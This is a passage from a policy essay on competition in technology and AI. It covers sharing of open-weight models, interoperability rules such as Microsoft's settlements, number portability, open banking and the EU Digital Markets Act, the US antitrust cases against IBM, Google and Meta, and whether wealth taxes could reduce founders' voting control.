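A developer could instead share weights only with approved universities, security firms or public bodies. Meta tried this in February 2023 with its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had leaked the weights to the public. One careless recipient would be enough to leak a dangerous model in the same way. Approved outsiders could examine a model on the developer's own computers, which avoids handing out copies but lets the developer end their access. In both cases somebody has to decide whom to trust, so knowledge spreads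 only to a chosen group and the developer keeps much of the control.

A government can publish models it pays for without forcing any company to open its own. The Swiss consortium trained its model on public supercomputers, and the House chairmen want an American programme of open-weight models. A public developer has no reason to hide its data, but it needs a great deal of money to stay near the frontier. It would still buy chips from the same few suppliers, unless the government followed Slawson's last resort and set up a national company to design and make them. A wealth tax could pay for such projects, so the two approaches could support each other here.

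Better records would do more to settle this dispute than better arguments would. Governments could see how much harm open release adds if investigators routinely reported which model an attacker had used and tested whether closed services would have refused or reported the same requests. The chairmen's bill of materials would show how many companies modify their models and how many only rent them from a host. If most rent, open weights have mainly given them a cheaper supplier.

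A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would also let researchers compare contractors with similar companies that could still use those models. If the contractors' costs rose sharply or their products fell behind, that would mean China's voluntary releases had been giving American companies the benefits a mandate is meant to provide. The case for requiring American developers to publish older models would then be much stronger.

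## Do interoperability rules shift power? Microsoft, banking and the EU's platform law

Interoperability rules require less of a company than a duty to publish its model would. Governments have imposed them on software, telephone and banking companies for decades, so there is a record to judge them by.

### What a connection is worth

Network effects protect whichever company is already large. Suppose a woman has 50 contacts who all use WhatsApp, and two of them also use a new messaging app. She values reaching each contact at 10 cents a month, WhatsApp's features at $3 and the new app's better features at $5. WhatsApp is worth $8 a month to her and the new app only $5.20, so she stays with WhatsApp. If a rule links the two apps, she can reach all 50 people from either one, and the new app is worth $10. Its maker can then compete without first rebuilding WhatsApp's network.

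The gain depends on how many people the link reaches. If WhatsApp users have to switch it on themselves, someone choosing between the apps will prefer the new one only when it reaches more than 30 of her contacts. For that to happen, at least 29 of the 48 contacts who use only WhatsApp, or about 60%, would have to find the setting and turn it on.

Economists call a link between rivals horizontal interoperability. Vertical interoperability lets add-on products work with a platform, as headphones work with a phone. A rule requiring vertical interoperability helps the makers of add-ons but does not weaken the platform's network. It may strengthen the network, since a phone is better if it works well with every brand of headphones. Such a rule threatens the platform only if an add-on could become a substitute for it.

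Adversarial interoperability, which Doctorow favours, can create either type of link without the owner's agreement. In the early 1990s Andrew Tridgell, an Australian student, worked out a protocol that Microsoft's systems used to share files by studying the messages that computers exchanged. His program, Samba, let other machines serve files to Windows PCs. The owner can try to block such links, especially if it runs the servers. When Microsoft made its chat program connect to AOL's in 1999, AOL kept changing its system to shut Microsoft out, and Microsoft eventually gave up.

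The owner can also sue. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking digital locks, with only a narrow exception for making programs work together. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes unauthorised access to computers. Facebook used it against Power Ventures, which let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that Power had broken the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had willingly given Power their passwords. Contracts are another obstacle. hiQ Labs, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn, persuaded an appeals court that this was probably not hacking, but lost in 2022 because it had breached LinkedIn's terms of use.

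### Microsoft's settlement in the United States

In the 1990s the US government thought Microsoft was suppressing Netscape's web browser, which might have replaced Windows as a base for other software. Programmers could write applications that ran inside the browser and would have worked on any operating system. The Justice Department and 20 states sued in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by pressing computer makers and internet providers to favour Internet Explorer, its own browser. In June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for its remaining businesses.

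An appeals court upheld the main finding a year later but threw out the breakup. It objected that Jackson had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had talked privately to reporters during the case. The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, stopped asking for a breakup and settled in November 2001.

Under the settlement, Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for installing rival programs. It had to disclose the Windows interfaces that its own add-on programs used, and license the protocols through which Windows PCs communicated with its servers. The government hoped that rival servers might then become the kind of threat Netscape had been.

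In January 2008, more than five years after the court approved the settlement, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended its disclosure requirements because Microsoft had still not finished the protocol documentation. The settlement expired in 2011. A few dozen companies licensed the protocols, but none produced a challenger to Windows, which still ran on about nine in ten personal computers.

Internet Explorer had around 95% of browser use in 2003, but Google's Chrome overtook it in 2012. Chrome and Firefox needed little from the disclosure rules, because anyone could already write a program for Windows. The ban on retaliation may have helped more, since it allowed Google to pay computer makers to install its software without their fearing punishment from Microsoft. Nobody has found a good way to measure this effect, and the spread of smartphones weakened Microsoft at the same time.

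### The long argument over server protocols

The European case concerned office servers, the machines that store a company's files and manage its user accounts. Sun Microsystems complained in 1998 that Microsoft would not tell it how Windows PCs communicated with these servers. In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to offer competitors complete and accurate documentation.

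The argument lasted almost four years. The Commission found Microsoft's first documentation unusable and in July 2006 fined the company another €280.5 million. Microsoft also wanted licensees to pay 2.98% of their product revenue for the information alone, which would have meant €298,000 a year for a company with annual server software sales of €10 million. In October 2007, a month after losing its main appeal, Microsoft cut this to a single payment of €10,000. The Commission then fined it €899 million for the earlier prices, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

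By then the original complainants had settled with Microsoft and left the case, Sun for nearly $2 billion in 2004 and Novell, another maker of server software, for $536 million. Samba's developers were the most important users of the information. They give their program away, so they could not have paid a royalty on sales, but a non-profit organisation paid the €10,000 fee for them in December 2007. Five years later they released a version that could manage the user accounts of an office full of Windows PCs. The ruling had a lasting use because makers of network storage boxes build on Samba.

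The ruling did not reverse Microsoft's lead. The Commission estimated Microsoft's share of office servers at 60% or more in 2004, and the share kept rising during the dispute. The fines came to about €1.64 billion, less than Microsoft earned in two months at the time, so the company could afford the delay. Samba gained from the ruling partly because it had already spent 15 years connecting to Microsoft's systems without permission, so it had a working product and users when the documents arrived.

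### Keeping a phone number

Having to give up their number discouraged customers from switching phone companies. From May 1993, American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they switched. The economist V. Brian Viard (2007) compared AT&T contracts with and without toll-free service, and found that AT&T cut its margins on the toll-free contracts as the change took effect.

In November 2003, American mobile customers gained the right to keep their phone numbers when they switched companies. Minjung Park (2011) found that prices then fell by almost 7% for the plans with the most minutes, nearly 5% for mid-sized plans and only 1% for the smallest. Heavy users had the most to gain from switching, so companies had to work hardest to keep them.

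Sean Lyons (2006) compared many countries and found that number portability lowered prices and led more customers to switch where transfers took five days or less, but had no clear effect where they took longer. In the United States, an independent administrator keeps the database that shows which company serves each number, so the company losing a customer does not run the system.

Number portability does not guarantee that small companies grow. After the United States introduced it, many customers moved to Verizon, already the biggest mobile company. Portability made it easier to leave a bad company, and AT&T Wireless lost many customers, partly because its computer systems were failing. A competitor bought it in 2004, leaving fewer companies in the market. Mengze Shi, Jeongwen Chiang and Byong-Duk Rhee (2006) argued from Hong Kong's experience that portability can help large networks if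 calls within a network are cheaper, because customers who are free to move will choose the network with the most people on it.

### Opening bank accounts to other firms

A bank that has handled a customer's salary and bills for years knows far more about them than a rival lender does. Open banking lets customers share this information with other companies. Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface for sharing it, which opened in January 2018. The banks had to pay for a separate body to write the standard and help new firms use it.

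*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2024), by Tania Babina and seven other economists, found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies and that venture capital investment in financial start-ups rose by roughly half after adoption. Countries where people trusted such start-ups were more likely to adopt the policy, so some of this growth might have happened anyway.

The British evidence is more convincing. An earlier rule made the large banks share credit data on businesses with a turnover below £25 million. Babina and her co-authors compared otherwise similar firms on either side of that line and found that those covered by the rule were more likely to start borrowing from a new lender. They also used a model to estimate who would lose from data sharing. People whose records show they are expensive to lend to may pay more, and so may people who refuse to share, because lenders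 will suspect they have something to hide.

About 15 million people and small businesses in Britain were using open banking by mid-2025, but a few large banks still hold much of the market. The Financial Conduct Authority found that the four biggest held about 64% of personal current accounts in 2021, down from 68% in 2018. Digital banks such as Monzo gained most of that lost share, mainly by offering better apps of their own.

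The EU's banking rules show how permitted and adversarial interoperability can work together. Before the law changed, many financial apps logged in with the customer's password and copied the figures from the screen. The EU required banks to give the companies behind these apps proper access from 2018. A technical standard that applied from 2019 let the companies use the customer's own login page if a bank's interface failed. Banks were exempt only if they showed their regulator that their interface worked well. Doctorow wants Facebook to face the same threat of companies bypassing its interface if it fails.

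### Linking to WhatsApp

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", very large platform companies named by the Commission. There are seven, and the main duties have applied since March 2024. The act requires messaging gatekeepers to connect with any competitor that asks, which in practice means Meta's WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. The requirement covers one-to-one messages first, then group chats, then voice and video calls four years after a service is listed. Meta must meet a reasonable request within three months, according to the European Commission.

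The first two apps to connect, the start-ups BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025. When Meta opened WhatsApp's group chats to other apps in December 2026, only BirdyChat, by then renamed Balsio, supported them (Stan 2026, *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*). WhatsApp users have to turn the link on first, which is the weakness in the example of the woman with 50 contacts.

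Established rivals have mostly chosen not to connect to WhatsApp. Threema, a Swiss app that identifies people by anonymous IDs, does not want to adapt to WhatsApp's phone numbers or send its users' data to a service whose code it cannot inspect. Signal also refuses on privacy grounds, according to Mimikama. Threema has a commercial reason as well. Interoperability makes a small app more useful to its existing users, but their friends no longer need to install it to reach them, and Threema depends on app sales.

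The terms of the link have deterred others. The Matrix Foundation (2024), which maintains an open messaging network, says the largest obstacle was that Meta would connect only people physically in Europe. An operator would have to check every user's location and might never cover its costs. The XMPP Standards Foundation's *Open Letter to Meta* objects to separate connections for each partner and calls for Meta to adopt a shared standard, as email does. Meta answers that security requires control over the link. Meta (2024) describes building the link on the encryption protocol that already protects WhatsApp, and Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) says the company preserves privacy guarantees "as far as possible".

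The Commission decided in April 2026 not to extend the interoperability duty to social networks. It found no clear demand for linking them, according to Agence Europe's *‘DMA’ fit for its time, says European Commission* (2026). This finding counts against Doctorow's main proposal, though people may struggle to judge how much they want something that has never existed.

### Opening the iPhone

Apple, Google and Microsoft must give other companies free access to the operating system features that their own products use. Companies have to request the features they want. Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025 and had released solutions for 22, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Google had received 57 by March 2026 and released none. Some requests may have been unreasonable, so these figures do not show how many were handled wrongly.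 But a small company may not be able to wait for a solution.

In March 2025 the Commission specified nine features that Apple had to open to makers of watches, headphones and similar devices. By December Apple had opened several of them, including easier pairing and better notifications, and the rest, such as automatic switching of sound between devices, were due during 2026. Somebody with an Apple Watch who leaves the iPhone has to replace the watch too. If other watches work equally well with an iPhone, more people will buy one they can keep when they change phones, so a vertical rule can make the platform itself easier to leave.

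The act also made Apple allow app stores other than its own. Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, reported that 65% of people who started to install its store on an iPhone gave up. Apple simplified the steps in July 2025, while the Commission was investigating it, and the figure fell to 25%. Epic has fought Apple in court for years and these are its own numbers, but the size of the change suggests that a few extra screens can greatly weaken the effect of such a rule.

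Apple is still fighting the rules. It argues that the Commission exceeded its powers in the interoperability decisions (MLex, *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA*, 2025). In July 2026 an EU court dismissed Apple's challenge to its status as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store (Court of Justice of the European Union, *the General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper*, 2026). Apple had also challenged the interoperability duty itself, but it did so at the wrong time and can try again (Crofts, *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing*, 2026). The separate case over the iPhone decisions remains open, according to *How Apple’s attack on interoperability failed* (2026) by FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software.

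### The 2026 orders to Google

On 16 July 2026 the Commission applied the act to AI. Its first decision that day covers 11 features of Android, the operating system on about 60% of Europe's phones. Google's assistant, Gemini, can wake when the phone's owner speaks, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, while assistants that people install themselves mostly cannot. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must give those assistants the same access free of charge by August 2027. By August 2028 it must also let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

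The other decision concerns search data. Google has handled more than 90% of European searches for decades, and it improves its results by tracking what people click. The act already required it to share such data with other search engines, but almost nobody took up its offer. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google had removed 90% to 100% of the unique queries and excluded AI chatbots that search the web. A small search engine most needs the unusual queries, because it sees too few of them to learn from.

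From January 2027 Google must share much more data, at a price based on the extra cost of providing it. A recipient can have the data for up to five years and may not use it to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results. To qualify, a recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of service there or, if it is younger, more than €50 million of investment. These conditions exclude people who would misuse the data, but also the smallest newcomers. OpenAI and other large AI developers are among the companies best placed to benefit, so the rule may shift power from Google to several other large companies.

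Google appealed both decisions in September 2026. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's claim that Android is already open. The decisions are binding but do not themselves impose a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). A company that breaks the act can be fined up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue.

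The Commission has also used ordinary antitrust law, which let it move faster. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days, while the Commission finished its investigation. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) calls this the first urgent order of its kind since 2019. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal.

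### Privacy, security and missing features

Google's privacy objection is serious. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, reports that Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, says people ask a search engine things they would not ask a spouse or a doctor, and that the data becomes easier to steal once it leaves Google. In a well-known precedent from 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

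Those reporters could link her searches because all of them carried the same number. The Commission's rules remove that link, so a recipient gets separate queries without accounts or exact times. Google must also delete queries with rare terms, such as full names or street addresses, and group each user with at least 1,000 others who share a location, device type and language. Auditors check every recipient before it gets the data and every year afterwards. This approach is far safer than AOL's release, but no one has tested it against a determined attacker at full scale. Deleting queries for privacy makes the data less useful, and the engineers who understand this trade-off best work for Google, which gains if the data is poor.

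Android raises a different security worry, that criminals could take control of an assistant that can read the screen and operate a banking app. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from a network of free-market think tanks, treats the proceedings against Google as a threat to security. But the danger already exists because Gemini has these abilities, and the rule extends them to more companies. For the most sensitive features, including automatic control of other apps, Google may admit only assistants that meet set standards, and independent outsiders will help certify them. The user also has to agree.

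Companies can also comply with equal-treatment rules by withholding or removing a feature for everyone. Apple released iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, in 2024 but held it back in the EU and blamed the act. Late in 2025 it decided to stop European iPhones from automatically passing their Wi-Fi passwords to an Apple Watch, which spared it from offering the same convenience to other watches. European customers lose these features, and the loss is hard to weigh against the benefits because the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists examples of new services but does not estimate their value to users.

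### Rules that worked and rules that did not

Some critics think access rules can never cure a monopoly, because they depend on a company that wants them to fail. This is why Narechania and Sitaraman would separate a platform from the businesses that compete on it. The US Supreme Court distrusts access rules for another reason, warning in a 2004 telephone case that forced sharing could discourage investment and turn judges into central planners.

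Britain's broadband market supports the first criticism. BT owned the lines into most homes and had to let competitors use them, but few did. In 2005 it agreed with the regulator, Ofcom, to run the lines through a separate division that had to treat BT's own retail business like any other customer. Competitors used about 200,000 lines at the end of that year and more than five million three years later. Ofcom had also cut the price competitors paid for a line, which accounts for some of the growth. BT's shareholders still owned the division, so the growth did not require a full breakup.

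The phone-number and banking cases suggest that access rules can also work without separation, provided the incumbent does not run the connection. An independent administrator holds the number database, and a separate body wrote Britain's banking standard. WhatsApp's link does not meet this condition, since Meta writes the protocol, admits the partners and designs the screen on which users turn it on. The phone and banking tasks were also narrow enough to check. A number either moves in time or does not, whereas lawyers spent years on whether Microsoft's protocol documentation was "complete and accurate".

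The newcomer also needs a way to earn money from the connection. A lender with access to a customer's bank records can make a loan, but Threema would have lost sales by connecting. Like the telephone makers that received Bell's patents but could not sell to Bell's local companies, it had a legal permission that was of little use to its business.

Even the successful rules mostly lowered prices or brought new firms into the margins of the market, without displacing the largest companies. They gave customers more power to leave but no say over how the product works.

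The two Google orders should do better than the WhatsApp link, because the companies that run rival assistants and search engines already have customers and badly want the access. The search order is easier to police, since auditors can count how many queries Google removes. Google redesigns Android every year, and each time the Commission will have to judge whether a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini. Many Android users may also have got used to Gemini by the August 2027 deadline, almost three and a half years after Google's duties began in March 2024.

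## Will courts act, and in time? IBM, Google and Meta

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's platform law, so the government usually has to sue a dominant company to open it up. The Justice Department or the FTC investigates, often for a year or more, and then files a complaint. Both sides collect documents and question witnesses. At the liability trial, a judge decides whether the company broke the law. Size alone is legal, so the government has to show that the company gained or kept a monopoly by improper means, such as contracts that shut out rivals. If the government wins, the judge holds a separate hearing on the remedy. Either side can appeal, and a higher court that finds a mistake can send the case back to the lower court.

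| Case | Complaint | Liability ruling | Remedy ruling | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | None | None | Government dropped it in January 1982, after 13 years |
| Google, search | October 2020 | August 2024, after 3.8 years | September 2025, after 4.9 years | Both sides appealing |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, after 4.9 years (Meta won) | None | FTC appealing |
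| Google, advertising | January 2023 | April 2025, after 2.2 years | September 2026, after 3.6 years | Google appealing |

### Thirteen years of IBM

The Justice Department sued IBM on the last working day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, accusing it of monopolising general-purpose computers. It later asked the court to break IBM into several competing companies. The trial began only in 1975 and took about 700 days in court. In January 1982 William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division under Ronald Reagan, dropped the case as "without merit".

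People still argue about whether the suit changed IBM anyway. IBM used to include software and services in the price of its computers, so customers had little reason to buy programs from anyone else. In June 1969, five months after the complaint, IBM announced that it would charge separately for software and services, and an independent software industry grew up afterward. IBM's managers had decided on the change in late 1968, so the complaint itself can't have prompted it, but they already knew that the Justice Department was investigating. Watts Humphrey, a manager who worked on the plan, later recalled that IBM's lawyers did not think they could defend the old practice in court.

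Tim Wu's essay *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2019) makes a larger claim, that IBM would have kept more control over its personal computer if it had not been facing a lawsuit. For the 1981 machine, IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and let Microsoft sell the system to other manufacturers. A simpler explanation is that IBM gave a small team about a year to build the computer, and buying finished parts was the quickest way to do it. The evidence that legal pressure changed IBM's software pricing is fairly good, but the claim about the personal computer rests mostly on a guess about motives.

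### What the search judge refused and ordered

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. Google was paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, and these payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the contracts had illegally protected a monopoly. Rivals received too few searches to learn what people clicked on, so they could not improve enough to attract more searches.

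The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for placement and share much of its search data. If those measures failed, it wanted Google to sell the Android operating system too. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September, Mehta refused both sales because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal contracts. He let the payments continue because some of Google's partners depend on them. He also declined to make Google show users a screen for choosing a search engine, because he found no proof that such screens help competitors.

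The judge did ban exclusive deals. Google may not require phone makers to carry its search engine or its Gemini assistant in return for access to its app store, and its contracts for default placement must end after a year.

This opens the market only if another company can afford to bid. Suppose Google earns $30 a year from each phone user and a rival with fewer advertisers earns $15. If Google offers the phone maker 40% of its revenue, or $12 a user, the rival has to offer more than 80% of its own to win, leaving it less than $3 a user to run a search engine, against Google's $18. The states argue similarly in their appeal that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

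Mehta's other remedies could help the rival earn more than $15. For six years Google must give "qualified competitors" part of its index (the catalogue of web pages it searches) and some records of how people use its results. The price is Google's marginal cost, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard. Google must also sell these competitors its search results and search advertisements while they develop their own.

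The two sides could not agree on the wording of the judgment, so Mehta settled it himself in December 2025. Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a competitor must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show every year that it still plans to compete to receive the data. Mehta expects Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to pass easily. Recipients may use the data only for search, search advertising or AI products that answer questions, and they need permission to share or sell it.

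### How chatbots changed the search case

ChatGPT appeared two years after the government sued Google. At the 2023 trial no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedy hearing did. Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search developer had been in decades, which made drastic measures seem less necessary.

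The same development led him to extend the order to AI products. Google wanted to keep the right to license Google Maps only to partners that also distributed Gemini, arguing that it had no monopoly in AI. Mehta refused, because Google could then have repeated with Gemini what it had done with search.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the ruling still leaves Google free to carry its search monopoly into AI. This overstates Google's freedom to do so through contracts. But Mehta rejected a ban on Google favouring its own products, so the company can keep building Gemini into search and Chrome, where hundreds of millions of people will find it without Google needing a contract to distribute it.

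Critics also doubt that the shared data will be enough. Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute fear that Mehta cut the government's proposal so much that it may no longer work, since Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as the next one. A commentary in Tech Policy Press cites a 2020 British estimate that Bing manages with an index about a fifth the size of Google's, and adds that an AI model may need only a smaller set of good pages. If that is right, a partial index could be quite useful to a chatbot. The greater risk, according to the commentary, is that the records of user behaviour will reach competitors too late or with too much missing.

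Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law and that this principle decides the case (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The federal and state governments want the appeals court to keep the finding against Google but reverse the decision on payments. The parties jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the judges then took six months to decide, the ruling would come more than six and a half years after the complaint, and the Supreme Court could still take the case.

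The remedy is still in dispute. In October 2026, 13 months after Mehta's ruling, Google told him that the government was demanding measures he had never intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

### Google's advertising exchange

The second Google case concerns advertising space on websites. A publisher uses an ad server to decide which advertisement fills each space, and an exchange auctions the space to advertisers. Google owns a leading ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and a leading exchange, AdX, which takes about a fifth of the revenue. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together (US Department of Justice, 2025).

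The department asked that Google sell AdX within a year, publish the code DFP uses to pick the winning advertisement, and sell the rest of DFP if competition did not recover. The code requirement would have been a small open-source mandate, letting publishers and rival exchanges check whether Google's server favoured Google's exchange, and adapt the code. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, reports a software expert's estimate that the work would take 24 months.

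Brinkema rejected all three requests on 2 September 2026. In an opinion unsealed later that month, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), she thought that a breakup would be too complex, that data sharing and interoperability could do the same job, and that courts do not use sales to cure unlawful tying. No buyer had committed to AdX, and she expected that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Google had stressed in its brief that the government's lead economist, answering Brinkema's questions, accepted that good, properly enforced conduct rules would make a sale unnecessary.

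Timing also mattered to Brinkema, who noted during closing arguments that conduct remedies could take effect during an appeal, while a sale probably could not (Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*). If an appeal froze the sale for 18 months and Google then had a year to find a buyer, AdX would not change hands until about spring 2029. Brinkema was also concerned about small publishers that use DFP for free, according to AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business*.

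Under her order, DFP has to work with other exchanges on the same terms as with AdX and give them the same live data. Google's main tool for buying advertisements may not steer bids towards its own exchange unless that serves the advertiser's goals. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, not the 15 that the government wanted. PubMatic, which competes with AdX, expects these rules to bring relief sooner than a breakup would have. PubMatic stands to gain from the rules, but it would probably have gained from a breakup too, so its view is some evidence that the rules will work faster.

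Enforcement is the weak point, because Google's engineers will still design both the server and the exchange. The exchange handles 55 million requests a second by Google's estimate, and a delay of a few thousandths of a second for outsiders could decide auctions without anyone noticing. The Current reports that Matthew Huppert, a Justice Department lawyer, predicted that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way". Brinkema nevertheless rejected almost all the proposed rules against retaliation.

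The department has praised the remedy but left room to appeal the refusal to order a sale (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Publishers such as Gannett and the Daily Mail are suing Google separately in New York and oppose its request to postpone their trial while it appeals.

### Meta and the market that moved

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to make it sell Instagram, bought for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp, bought for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC argued that Meta dominated "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, where its main remaining competitor was Snapchat.

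Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a current monopoly, whether or not it had one in the past, and he thought the market had to include TikTok and YouTube. He relied partly on natural experiments. When India banned TikTok in 2020, for example, many of its users there spent more time on Meta's apps, which suggests they saw those apps as substitutes for TikTok.

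The FTC said in January 2026 that it would continue the case, and its appeal is pending. Meta answers that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). The figures support Boasberg's view of the market, but Meta chose what to put in those feeds. By changing its product during a five-year lawsuit, a company can also change the market in which the court will judge it.

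The FTC had a much earlier chance to act in 2012, when it reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram and let it go ahead. Stopping a merger in advance takes months rather than years, but Instagram then had about a dozen employees and no revenue, and the FTC would have had to persuade a judge that the company might one day threaten Facebook.

### Is caution protecting the public?

Federal enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). The Supreme Court said in 1961 that judges should resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour once it has proved a violation. But the appeals court in the Microsoft case held that an illegal act does not by itself justify every measure that might increase competition. Mehta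 followed both precedents, giving the government the benefit of the doubt only after it had produced evidence for a remedy.

Defenders of the judges think this caution prevents harm. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, finds Mehta's decision careful and agrees with his refusal to order a breakup. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that nobody could guarantee a better owner for Google's advertising business, and that a buyer with less money to invest might raise costs and let quality decline. The Progressive Policy Institute adds that sharing orders should leave Google and its competitors a reason to innovate.

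Critics reply that the judges found serious lawbreaking by Google and then left the company in place. Its parent company, Alphabet, gained 45% in value, or about $1.3 trillion, in the year after Mehta's ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Much of that gain reflects enthusiasm about AI, so it does not measure how weak the remedy is, but shareholders clearly did not expect the remedy to cost them much. Montoya makes the better point that Brinkema tried not to disrupt a market that was stable only because a monopolist controlled it.

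The caution seems most reasonable where the government asked for the sale of something unconnected with the offence, as with Chrome. It is harder to defend for AdX, which was part of the offence. The Justice Department may also have made both refusals more likely by asking for so much at once.

### Would rules written in advance be faster?

The search case took more than 14 times as long to get from complaint to Mehta's remedy as the roughly four months by which closed AI models lead the best open ones. If the government sued an AI developer today, the models in the complaint would be long obsolete by the time it got a remedy, which would come in the summer of 2030 at the pace of the advertising case or in late 2031 at the pace of the search case.

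Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules written in advance for this reason, but Europe's experience is less encouraging than their argument suggests, because companies can fight over the details of a regulation for as long as they can fight a lawsuit. The European Commission proposed its platform law in December 2020, two months after the United States sued Google over search. The Commission's detailed order requiring Google to share search data takes effect in January 2027, more than a year after Mehta's ruling.

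The EU's rules save time once they are in force, because the Commission does not have to prove a monopoly again each time it wants to open another feature. The American government, by contrast, has needed separate cases for Google's search engine and its advertising exchange. But rules can become outdated. The EU drew up its list of covered services before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots are not on it as a category, so the Commission has had to reach them through Android and search. Judge Mehta took longer, which let him write an order in the Google search case that covered chatbots by name.

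The United States came close to passing its own law. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16 to 6 for a bill that would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but the full Senate never voted on it.

Lawsuits are probably fast enough for the parts of the AI industry that change slowly. Google handled about 90% of American searches when the government sued, and Mehta found five years later that no rival had taken any market share from it. Dominant positions in cloud computing, chip software and default placement on phones could be similarly durable, so a remedy that arrives in 2031 might still matter there. For competition between models, only an emergency order like the Commission's over WhatsApp could come in time. American judges can issue such orders but rarely do in monopoly cases.

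## Can a wealth tax reach control, and can it be passed?

American courts have not broken up Google or Meta or reduced their founders' voting power. A wealth tax would apply to the founders without proof that their companies broke the law. But a founder can pay such a tax for years and keep control, and may never lose it if the company helps.

### A founder who sells to pay

Suppose a founder holds 12 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and other people hold the remaining 88, with one vote each. The founder has 120 of the 208 votes, or 58%. A government then taxes the founder's fortune at 2% a year, and the founder pays by selling 2% of the shares they still hold every year. Each share drops to one vote when it is sold, as Meta's do.

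| Year | Founder's shares (of 100) | Founder's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 57.7% |
| 5 | 10.8 | 54.9% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 52.1% |
| 14 | 9.0 | 49.9% |
| 20 | 8.0 | 46.5% |
| 30 | 6.5 | 41.2% |

If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of the shares for a majority of votes, and so keeps that majority until year 14. The founder would still have control after that, because many small shareholders never vote and someone with 46% of the votes would win almost every contest.

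The example assumes that the founder owns nothing else, nobody else has ten-vote shares, and the number of shares stays the same. If the company bought back 2% of its shares from other people every year, the founder's percentage of the votes would not fall. The example also ignores tax on the share sales. A Californian founder who paid almost nothing for the shares would owe about 37% of the proceeds in federal and state tax, so would have to sell more and would lose the voting majority in year 9. The founder would lose it in year 17 under Zucman's plan, which only tops up what billionaires already pay, and in year 2 under Piketty's 20% rate.

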